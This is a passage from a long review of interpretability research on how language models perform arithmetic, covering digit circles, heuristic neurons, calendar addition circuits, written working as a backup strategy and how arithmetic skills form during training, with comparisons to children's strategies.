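A second proposal is closer to the arithmetic children learn at school. Llama 3 8B has a single token for 375, but in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) found that the token's vector contains a separate circle for each of the three digits. They could recover all the digits of a number from these circles 91% of the time, but could recover the whole number from a single circle less than 1% of the time.

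Levy and Geva also altered the circles. In the prompt "375 + 0 =", moving the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle should turn 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. This gave exactly the intended answer for 10% of numbers, and for 15% when they moved the units or hundreds digit instead. About half of the answers were close, such as those with the digit off by one. A random replacement would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the digit circles affect the answer. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also store numbers in other ways.

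A circle for the tens digit is hard to tell apart from Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 100. The number 73 is at 252° on the first and 263° on the second. The difference matters more when the model adds, because a method that handles the tens digits separately must account for carries.

*Modular Arithmetic* looks for neurons that add the digits in each position. Tanja Baeumel and four colleagues used three-digit sums without carries, and ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished one pair of digits from another. For example, a neuron that responds alike to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 may be involved in adding 7 and 1. They assigned such neurons to a units, tens or hundreds circuit, then tested each circuit by patching. While the model processed 347 + 231, which is 578, they replaced the units circuit's activity with its activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. This changed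 only the last digit of the answer, giving 573.

The patch often failed, though. The table shows how often it changed the model's answer to the intended one across 200 pairs of problems for each operation.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
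| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These are also the best results for each circuit from the seven cut-offs the researchers tried when deciding which neurons belonged to it. The patches were large, too. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in an average layer belonged to one of the digit circuits for addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5% of each layer. When the researchers patched the units circuit, the original answer's probability fell by 79 percentage points on average. The intended answer gained 31 points, other mixtures of the two results' digits gained 18, and answers that weren't such mixtures gained about 30. The circuits clearly influence particular digits, but they are far from independent units that researchers can swap freely.

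Carries seem to depend on something other than the units circuit. When the researchers patched that circuit with its activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, the answer to 347 + 231 moved mainly towards 572 and much less towards 582, the result with a carried 1. A circle with period 10 would produce this pattern, because 12 and 2 have the same position on it.

The researchers suggest that heuristic neurons are fragments of the digit circuits. They examined the 20 highest-ranked neurons per circuit in each of ten layers of Llama 3 8B, and many had patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues describe. One that fires for even results belongs to the units circuit, and one that fires for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds circuit. Other heuristics are harder to explain this way. The subtraction neuron for answers from 150 to 180 must depend on both the hundreds and tens digits,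 since a neuron that depended only on the tens digit would also fire for answers from 250 to 280.

### One addition module for numbers, months and weekdays

The best evidence that a model works out a sum before using it comes from questions about the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 into February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could get the answer by moving halfway round.

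Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching. They located the part of the vector that holds the result and copied it from a month question into an ordinary sum. In more than 60% of cases, the model then answered with the month question's correct sum, such as 14, or with that number plus 100. (14 and 114 have the same position on any circle whose period divides 100.) Questions with the same answer could produce different numbers, such as 9 or 21 for September, depending on how many months they added. Even when the model had named the wrong month, the copied result was the correct sum 63% of the time. Copying from ordinary sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours also worked, though not every time.

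The model thus produces the sum as an intermediate result in one step and uses it in the next, much as a child does in decomposition. A strict bag of heuristics has no such sequence of steps.

Much of the adding happens in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons there, about 0.2% of the total, that contribute most directly to the sum. They switched off these neurons in one test and every other neuron in the same MLP in another. For the calendar questions, the table covers additions of up to one full cycle.

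| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons off | All others in the MLP off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the contributions within each group add up to the right position on its circle. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When the researchers switched off only these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as the scores for 73 and 74 would suggest.

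These neurons could also help with the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two signals. For calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one signal that depended on the starting point and another on the number to add. The product of these signals is the kind of term that appears in the identity. For ordinary sums, though, each signal depended on both numbers, so it is still unclear how the model combines 27 and 46.

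The 28 neurons do not replace the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues found for addition in Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues removed all but the 28 from a single layer and left the other layers working. Many heuristic neurons in later layers may convert the sum into an answer, while others may contribute information that the 28 lack. With only those 28, most errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the list probably leaves out some neurons with long periods.

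To test the circles, Feucht and colleagues moved all of them to the positions for a chosen number. For four months after March, where the sum is 7, moving the circles to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. Results also varied between questions. For "seven months after January", they could change the answer to most other months, but for "three months after January" it hardly changed. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because a change of normal size should be enough if the model relied only on these circles.

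### The reply from the bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but they argue that these are "only a part of a more complex mechanism". They were responding to a 2024 study in which Zhou and colleagues examined models with extra training on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark had not yet published their results. In their view, models also use many other kinds of features, along with heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. If Nikankin and colleagues are right, a heuristic neuron may well take its input from a circle, so finding circles does not refute their account.

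Kantamneni and Tegmark's results on multiplication and division support the reply, since the helix described the numbers less well there. Some of the division neurons in Llama 3 8B also support it, because they favour a few unrelated answers and have no obvious place on a circle. But range neurons are weaker evidence against the circles than they seem, because enough waves of different lengths can add up to any pattern of numbers. The helix claim is testable only because it is limited to four periods and a line, which were nearly enough for addition.

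Finding waves in a model's representations of numbers is not enough to show what algorithm it uses. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including a plain list of how often each number occurs in a body of text, which cannot do addition. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger wave with period 10, but a simple classifier using its vectors identified a number's last digit no better than chance. With the transformer's vectors, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fu and colleagues proved that a wave is necessary for this kind of classification but not sufficient. This is a problem for studies that infer an algorithm from waves alone. It is less of a problem for Kantamneni and Tegmark, and for Feucht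 and colleagues, because both groups changed the circles and saw the answers change.

The two readings may also both be right about the same model. Sasaki and colleagues, who found that models compare lengths using separate cues for numbers and units, note that heuristics and exact computation can coexist. The calendar experiments are good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B often computes a sum as an intermediate result. They are compatible with the model using thousands of heuristic neurons, but not with those neurons contributing to the answer in no particular order.

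### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have already mistaken one method for two in much smaller networks. These networks learn modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, such as 59. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that some of these networks used the Clock, while others used a different circuit, the Pizza.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm adds the two points on the circle as vectors, which gives the direction of the point halfway between them. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252° and 46 is at 216°, so the halfway direction is 234°. Later layers can double this to 468°, which is one full turn plus 108°, the position of 3. The Pizza algorithm works less well when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. For 27 and 42, which are on opposite sides, the halfway point is the centre, which has no direction.

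Zhong and colleagues had used this dependence on distance to distinguish Pizza networks from Clock networks. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, found it in both. They grouped all the neurons with the same period and studied the shape each group formed, rather than interpreting neurons one at a time. In the first layer, the supposed Clock and Pizza networks both formed the filled disc that results from adding points on a circle. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock formed this disc. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock does not arise naturally.

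This gives some support to the view that a bag of heuristics could be one algorithm, since neurons that seem unrelated individually can form a simple shape together. It also weakens the case for the Clock in particular. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed where the sum's position appears but not how the model computes it, and adding points would produce the same position. Still, these small networks learn only modular addition, and a language model trained on ordinary text might do something else.

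### Observations that could decide between the readings

Errors are poor evidence for whether the heuristics are parts of a single algorithm. An algorithm that represents numbers on circles would produce answers that are wrong by ten, but so would a bag of heuristics in which the neurons for the last digit are reliable and those for the tens are weak.

A better test would measure how strongly a neuron for sums ending in 3 responds to sums ending in 2 and 4. If the neuron uses a circular representation of the last digit, it should respond more to these than to sums ending in 8, at least before it applies any threshold. If it instead depends on separate detectors for pairs of digits, such as 7 and 6, we wouldn't expect its response to vary with how close the last digit is to 3.

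Another approach is to ask the same sum in words. A model with one general method for adding should be able to use it for "twenty-seven plus forty-six". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on additions and subtractions in digits and in words. The median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. They then selected the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for each format. Of the neurons selected for digits or English, only about 15% were selected for both. The models were more likely to answer problems in words correctly when those problems engaged the neurons for digits, and almost always failed when those neurons played little part.

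The small overlap is only weak evidence that the model uses separate tricks for the adding itself in each format. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1% of the MLP neurons is about 4,600. If the model used the same 28 neurons in layer 18 to add in both formats, but different neurons to recognise the numbers and produce the answer, the lists would still barely overlap. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell which neurons two formats share, but not what those neurons compute.

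The most direct test would change the sum partway through the calculation, without making the circles larger than normal. While the model processes 27 + 46, a researcher could move the circles after layer 18 from 73 to 74 and record the heuristic neurons in later layers. If these neurons depend on a sum the model has already computed, the ones for odd answers and answers ending in 3 should stop firing together, and the ones for even answers and answers ending in 4 should start. If each neuron works from 27 and 46 separately, many should keep firing as they did for 73.

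## Does a language model switch methods between problems?

When Siegler and Shrager gave children the same sum twice in close succession, about a third of them changed strategy. A language model can't switch methods like this when it answers immediately, because its weights are fixed and the same prompt leads to the same calculation in every forward pass. It could still use one method for 3 + 4 and another for 3,482 + 7,159, much as Groen thought children recalled the doubles and counted out other sums. It could also switch methods in what it writes. Developers usually have a model pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce a bare answer on one run and several lines of working on the next.

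### Different circuits for short and long numbers

In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) looked for a change of method inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They sorted additions into 64 classes by digit count, from one digit plus one digit up to eight plus eight. For each class, they used activation patching to find the most important attention heads.

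The important heads fell into three patterns. When both numbers had the same length, most were in layers 14 to 17. When one number had a single digit, they clustered in the early and late layers. For all other sums, they were spread through the network, and many also mattered for the simpler cases. Sun and colleagues call the changes between these patterns "algorithmic phase transitions". They suggest that the model recalls the answers to one-digit sums and reuses that circuit for longer numbers, as a child recalls 8 + 6 while adding in columns. This is only a hypothesis, because we can't tell from the position of the heads whether the model recalls an answer or does a short calculation.

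They patched only attention heads because they assumed that heads carry out algorithms while MLPs mostly store facts. But if Gemma works like Llama 3 8B, where heads copy the numbers and MLPs produce the answer, using different heads may only mean that the model collects the digits from different places. Gemma reads each digit as a separate token, so digits that belong in the same column are further apart in longer sums.

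Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied the same model with a measure that included the MLPs. He scored the importance of more than 79,000 connections between components for each of the 64 classes, then calculated how closely the rankings agreed for each pair of classes. The number of distinct circuits depends on how closely two rankings must agree to count as the same circuit.

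| Correlation required | Groups of sums with similar circuits |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | About 5 |
| Close to 1 | 64 |

At 0.6, the groups were numbers of equal length, numbers whose lengths differ by one, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. Gemma therefore seems to use a common core for all additions and adjust it for the length of the numbers. Whether this counts as one method or five depends partly on how "method" is defined.

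Gemma's accuracy also differed between groups and was higher when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Gemma therefore seems to have no equivalent of the step in the min strategy that puts the larger number first. But a single procedure that sometimes misaligns digits could also be less accurate on some lengths than on others. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested seven models on sums of up to 100 digits and found many misalignment errors. In the six models that worked without a code tool, misaligned digits and mistaken carries accounted for at least 56% of the errors.

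### Shared neurons for symbols, code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same small-number calculations as equations, lines of Python code and word problems. They then looked for neurons from the middle of the network onward that were important in all three forms. In Llama 3 8B, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction when the attention heads and earlier layers were left intact. Switching off only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

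Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved when they were written as code or as a word problem but got wrong when they were written as an equation. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come mostly from different activity in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each form.

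The high repair rate is weaker evidence for a shared method than it looks, because the copied activity may already contain the answer. A simple classifier could read the answer from the model's vectors by about layer 19, and the copied neurons are in layers 16 through the last. The experiment therefore shows that the model expresses its answers through the same neurons in all three forms, but it is weaker evidence of how the model arrived at them.

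Only 54% of the shared neurons for addition matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 31%. This test is strict because a neuron can match several types and fails if even one differs. The average agreement between two forms was 0.75, where 1 means identical labels.

### How both results can hold

Sun and his colleagues changed the length of the numbers and looked mainly at how information moves through the whole network, while Naganna and colleagues changed the wording and looked at neurons near the end of the network. A model could collect the numbers by different routes and still use the same late neurons to produce the answer. Research by Mamidanna and colleagues, which Naganna and colleagues cite, supports this. It found that a small set of attention connections was enough to bring the numbers together in plain sums, but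 not in word problems or code.

Different routes to the same neurons are alternative strategies only if one can replace the other, as counting can replace recall. Researchers could test this in Gemma by leaving active only the components for one group of sums and checking whether the model could still solve sums from another group, perhaps less accurately. If it could, the two groups' circuits would be alternative strategies. If it could not, they might be separate methods, each suited to its own sums, or parts of one larger method.

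### Written working as a backup strategy

Written working fits the idea of a strategy better than a group of neurons does, because it takes the model all the way to an answer. But it still relies partly on immediate answering. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15" as one step has to produce 15 in a forward pass, just as a child who uses decomposition has to recall the smaller sums.

Written working counts as a backup strategy in Siegler's sense only if it appears more often on problems where an immediate answer is unreliable. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to Siegler and Lemaire's choice/no-choice method. In one condition, they told 29 open-weight models to reason step by step. In another, they wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 more tokens, which left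 no room for working. In the third, they asked for only the final answer but did not limit the length of the response.

In the third condition, the models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the grade-school word problems and 43% of the competition problems. On the competition problems, they tended to write more where their immediate answers were worse. Their forced immediate answers were right on 18% of the problems where they wrote more than 16 tokens, compared with 28% of the problems they answered briefly. Writing at length raised accuracy on the first group from 18% to 38%.

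These percentages combine different models, but most individual models showed the same tendency. Ariel and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the other models' forced answers were wrong. For every 10 points of difficulty, the odds of a long reply rose by a factor of 1.11. A model that gave long replies to 30% of easy problems would give them to about 42% of problems 50 points harder. Children's choices can change much more sharply, as Siegler's preschoolers showed with 2 + 2 and 4 + 3.

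A long reply is also only a rough sign of step-by-step working. About a third of the long replies to mathematics problems contained no step towards the answer, only extra text such as a restatement of the question.

A tool that runs code could also serve as a backup. Bie and colleagues asked models to add two numbers and "write just the answer". Without such a tool, every model made more mistakes as the numbers got longer, and most already made some at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. It usually wrote a short program, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly. But the tool would be a backup strategy only if Gemini used it more on the sums it would otherwise get wrong.

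### Longer working on harder sums

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, counted the tokens that two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, wrote on 168 simple arithmetic problems that 60 people had also solved. Half of the problems used numerals and half used words. The models wrote more tokens when a problem involved subtraction instead of addition, a sum with a carry, three numbers instead of two, or, with one exception, two-digit numbers. People took longer on the same kinds of problem.

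Some of these differences could arise simply because a model that restates the problem writes more when the problem is longer. Carrying is a better test, because sums with and without a carry can have the same length. For problems written in numerals, carries significantly lengthened the larger model's working, just as they lengthened people's response times. For problems written in words, carries had no reliable effect in people or in the models.

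A model may write more working for one problem than another without changing its method. For example, a model that always adds column by column may write an extra line for each carry. The same caution applies to the broader finding that Hu and Wang set out to test. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports that the length of a model's working predicts people's reaction times, within and between types of task. MIT News adds that arithmetic was the least demanding type for both models and people.

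Models can also write much more than a problem requires. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to add 2 and 3. Its reply used 901 tokens and contained 13 solutions. The first gave the answer as 5. Later ones split the sum into smaller steps, counted imaginary objects, checked the result by subtraction, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals. Another language model sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies.

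Three of the seven (recall, decomposition and counting) resemble what children do. But children turn to counting when recall fails, whereas QwQ counted after it had already given the right answer. On competition mathematics, QwQ and another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, produced more solutions per reply for easy problems than for hard ones. They still used more tokens in total on harder problems, so each solution to a hard problem was presumably longer.

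Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, found that longer working can come with lower accuracy. On 14 basic tasks, including adding lists of numbers, Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens per problem and got 79% right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, averaged 6,781 tokens and got 70% right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how models write too much on simple problems and reason too little on complex ones.

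This is consistent with Hu and Wang's results, because the working can get longer as problems get harder even if it is far too long to begin with. But it suggests that models produce much of their working on easy sums by default rather than because they need it. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models added very well with or without long reasoning, but needed it for multiplication and division. So a capable model rarely needs a backup strategy for short sums.

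### Choices that the prompt, the developer or a router makes

In Ariel and colleagues' experiment, the wording of the prompt affected whether the models wrote out their working far more than the difficulty of the problem did. With no instruction about working, the models wrote at length on nearly every grade-school problem. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", they still showed it on a third of the problems. Including five solved problems with only their answers in the prompt cut the share of responses with working from 44% to 4%. A child may also count less if her teacher tells her not to, so a researcher who wants to study children's choice of strategy has to let them choose freely.

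In commercial systems, software outside the model may determine which method is used before the model receives the question. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, GPT-5 sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity. A user might therefore see an immediate answer to 3 + 4 and pages of working for a proof, without either model having selected between these approaches. Providers also sell reasoning effort as a setting, because longer working costs more. For simple arithmetic, though, Hu and Wang found that changing this setting from low to high barely affected the number of tokens. They infer that the models had learned during training how much to write for each kind of problem, and that the setting works mainly as an upper limit.

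Developers can also train a model to write less. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ on its own replies after removing redundant solutions, which cut the tokens it used on competition problems by 49% without lowering accuracy. Such a model may answer 2 + 3 immediately because its training rewarded short replies to problems of that kind. Children's choices also depend on past experience, so this alone would not rule out the comparison. The comparison depends on whether the model responds to how reliable its answer to the present problem is, or only to features such as the length of the numbers.

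### Confidence as a trigger for working

In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a system that works much like Siegler and Shrager's 1984 model. The language model answers immediately, and a program then measures the model's confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the model solves the problem again with written reasoning.

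One of their four measures is the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. If the invented strengths for 3 + 4 from earlier were probabilities, the margin would be 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 for the flat distribution and 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 for the peaked one. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would write out its working only for the flat distribution.

With the best measures, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B reasoned on about 30% to 40% fewer questions and were as accurate as when they reasoned on every question. The margin was among the best measures for GPT-OSS-20B, but asking the model whether its answer was true worked better for Qwen3-32B. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, no measure consistently beat choosing questions at random. The system also avoided little reasoning on grade-school word problems, because the models' immediate answers were mostly wrong.

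A model's immediate answer thus often comes with usable information about its reliability. The experiment does not show that the model uses this information on its own, because the researchers' program applied the threshold and asked for the second attempt. Low confidence is also not always a good reason to write more. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of the reasoning mattered mainly on questions a model could solve some of the time, and made little difference on those it found easy or could almost never solve.

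### The same sum on different runs

Running a model several times on the same problem is the closest equivalent to giving a child the same sum twice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counted the valid strategies that four models used on harder mathematics problems. The models found fewer strategies than a reference set of human solutions contained. Repeated runs on 20 of the problems uncovered additional strategies, with smaller gains each time. So a model can use different methods on different runs of the same problem.

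Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, sampled 32 replies to each plain arithmetic problem from eight reasoning models. The problems used numbers of one to ten digits, in ordinary notation and in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. Every addition problem in ordinary notation had at least one correct reply. On three-digit additions in base 7, the smallest model was right 8% of the time on its first attempt, but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts.

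One unreliable method could produce most of such a large gain, without any search through different methods. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%. Liu and colleagues scored only the answers, so we can't tell from their results whether the model tried different methods or repeated the same one.

None of these experiments records which method a model writes out for the same simple sum on different runs. A direct test could combine Liu and colleagues' repeated sampling with the three conditions that Ariel and colleagues used:

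1. Choose sums of equal length that one model gets right immediately on some occasions but not others. Single-digit sums are too easy for most current models.
2. Sample many replies to each sum with an immediate answer forced, with working required, and with a neutral prompt that leaves the choice open. Keep the effort setting fixed and use no router.
3. Classify each free reply by method, such as a bare answer, column addition, or rounding and adjusting (398 + 257 = 400 + 257 − 2).
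4. Compare how often the model writes out working for each sum with how often its forced immediate answers to that sum are wrong.

Raters should not mistake a new layout for a new method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) provides a useful control in which one prompt asks for three different methods and another asks for one method in three formats. Raters should be able to tell the two sets of replies apart before they classify anything else.

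If a model writes out steps as a backup strategy, it should do so most often on the sums where its immediate answers are least reliable, even though all the sums are equally long. It should also answer some sums directly on one run and write out steps for them on the next.

The researchers would also need to check that the model uses the steps it writes, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying did not match the calculation Lindsey and colleagues traced. Suppose the model writes "400 + 257 = 657" on its way to 655. They could change 657 to 667 and let the model continue. An answer of 665 would show that it relied on the written step, while 655 would mean that it corrected the error or reached the answer some other way.

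## How arithmetic heuristics form during training

A child's mix of strategies shifts over months and years of practice. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the change across checkpoints, the copies of the model that its developers saved during training. If the model's strategies changed in overlapping waves, early checkpoints would mostly add by one method, late ones by another, and those in between by both.

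### Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000

Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B, whose training took 143,000 steps. They examined the final model and earlier checkpoints at intervals of 10,000 steps. They stopped at step 23,000, the earliest of these checkpoints with good arithmetic performance. ("Good" is relative, since even the final model gets most additions wrong.)

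"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" first checked when the final model's heuristic neurons had appeared. It counted a neuron as present at an earlier checkpoint if the neuron already matched the same heuristic there. The share of the final heuristic neurons already present rose gradually during training. Some rise was inevitable, because the share is 100% at the last checkpoint by definition. The gradual rise suggests that neurons took on their final roles at different times, but it doesn't show what the model relied on before then.

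The researchers compared two versions of the circuit at each checkpoint. One kept all the heuristic neurons, and the other kept only those that would still have the same role at the end of training. The lasting neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average. For example, if all the heuristic neurons gave a faithfulness of 0.80, the lasting ones alone would give about 0.63. The model later dropped the other heuristics or moved them to different neurons. The comparison counts a moved heuristic as lost, so 79% may understate how much stayed the same.

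The researchers also tested whether the model did arithmetic in a quite different way at early checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they took 50 problems per operation that the model solved, and switched off 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fitted the problem. Accuracy always fell much further than when they switched off randomly chosen heuristic neurons, and removing 25 per layer brought it close to zero at every checkpoint. If the model had a complete second method that used other neurons, such as recalling memorised sums, it should still have got some answers right. The test could still miss a second method that passed its answers through the same neurons.

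In these results, one kind of mechanism grows instead of giving way to another. Pythia-6.9B combined many partial contributions at both step 63,000 and step 143,000, and by the end more of them came from the lasting neurons. This is more like a child getting better at counting than a child moving from counting to recall, where either method can produce the answer on its own.

### What the Pythia analysis leaves out

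By step 23,000, the model had processed about a sixth of its training text, or roughly 48 billion tokens. It could have used and abandoned an earlier method by then. The tests needed problems that the model solved correctly, and a model that can't yet add solves few. But wrong answers can also reveal a method. For instance, a model that always repeated the larger number would be following a rule, though an incorrect one.

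The smooth rise could also hide sudden changes, because it is an average over all types of heuristic and all four operations. If ten neurons each switched abruptly to their final role, one at each of ten successive checkpoints, the share of neurons in their final role would rise by ten percentage points per checkpoint, even though no neuron changed gradually. Siegler's warning about averages applies here too. The evidence shows that the collection of heuristics grew gradually, but individual heuristics may have appeared suddenly.

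### Heuristics that rise and fall

In a different task, researchers have found methods that replace one another. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could name the country that its training text mentions more often, which is France. It could also name whichever country comes first or last in the question, or compare the areas and answer Brazil. At each checkpoint, the researchers used mention frequency, order in the question and area to predict the model's choices, right or wrong, and measured how much worse the predictions became without each one.

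In small models trained on ordinary text with 0.1% example comparisons, frequency mattered most around step 200, and its influence had faded by step 1,000. Position then had the most influence, and from about step 2,500 the true areas mattered more and more. With ten times as many examples, the models skipped the position phase. With a tenth as many, or none, they never learned to compare areas.

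Much larger models followed the same order. In the OLMo-2 family, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never progressed past relying on position. The 13-billion model began to compare areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. At the 32-billion model's first public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more familiar name is usually the wrong answer.

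Chan and colleagues suspected that the frequency phase had begun before the first public checkpoint. They repeated the first 1,000 training steps of the 1-billion-parameter model and found that frequency already dominated most tasks within 200 steps. A study that began with a competent model would have missed this phase, so the missing early checkpoints in the Pythia analysis are a more serious gap.

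This is the closest parallel in large language model training to the overlapping waves of children's strategies. The phases overlap, and the first never quite disappears in the small models, which remained more accurate when the right answer was also the more familiar name. Each rule can also answer a two-way question by itself, which most arithmetic heuristics can't do for a sum. But the analysis predicts choices by adding up the influence of frequency, position and area, so it can't show whether the model switches rules from question to question or weighs all three every time.

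*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traces such a shift between methods inside a much smaller network, a two-layer transformer. The researchers showed the network two handwritten characters with labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of them. The network could copy the matching character's label, or it could remember from training which label the character usually had and pick that one out of the two on show. To tell the methods apart, the researchers swapped the two labels. Early in training the network mostly copied, and later it mostly relied on memory. Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from copying to memory.

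The two methods shared most of the second layer, and the model switched from one to the other through changes in the first layer. A transformer can therefore replace one strategy with another gradually. This makes it more informative that Nikankin and colleagues found no such replacement in Pythia-6.9B after step 23,000.

### Sums without carrying before sums with it

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, followed a single-layer transformer from the start of its training. It learned only arithmetic, including sums of two five-digit numbers with random digits. The researchers tracked its errors separately for columns with no carry, columns that receive a carry, and columns that receive one and pass another on. Errors fell fastest where there was no carry, and more slowly and erratically for chained carries.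 The model also learned the units digit, which never receives a carry, well before the others.

They saw this order as similar to how humans learn. They also found that methods that help people, such as written working, helped the model, and suggested that language models "may share cognitive processes with human learners in arithmetic".

The order is weak evidence for that, because almost any learner would show the same order. A column without a carry depends on two digits, while a column at the end of a chain of carries depends on six or more. The hardest cases are also rare, so the model gets much less practice with them. With random digits, only about 5% of columns add up to 9 and receive a carry, which they then pass on.

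Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that models learn a much wider range of skills in a stable order. They tested nine language models on 91 simple tasks during training and recorded when each model passed a fixed level of accuracy on each task. The order was very similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late, and they usually learned tasks that combined two skills after the skills themselves. Neural networks generally tend to learn simpler functions first, so they would learn easy tasks before hard ones whether or not they learned arithmetic as children do.

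Models often don't learn the parts of addition in a distinctively human order, though it would be more telling if they did. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. The models learned the highest digit of the answer first and the units digit last, the reverse of the order in which children work through the columns at school. The order stayed the same when the models had to write the answer from the units upward. Larger models also learned the digits in this order, as did Pythia-1B, a language model the researchers trained further on these sums.

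Zhao and colleagues attribute the order to how much a single digit in the problem helps predict each digit of the total. In 349 + 102 + 382 + 907, the 3 at the start of 349 makes some totals more likely than others, so it helps a little with the thousands digit even if the model ignores the other numbers. But the 9 at the end of 349 doesn't help predict the last digit of the total unless the model combines it with the other three last digits. In one test, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The model's accuracy on most of the lower digits then stayed near chance, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The model apparently needed to learn the highest digit before it could make progress on the rest.

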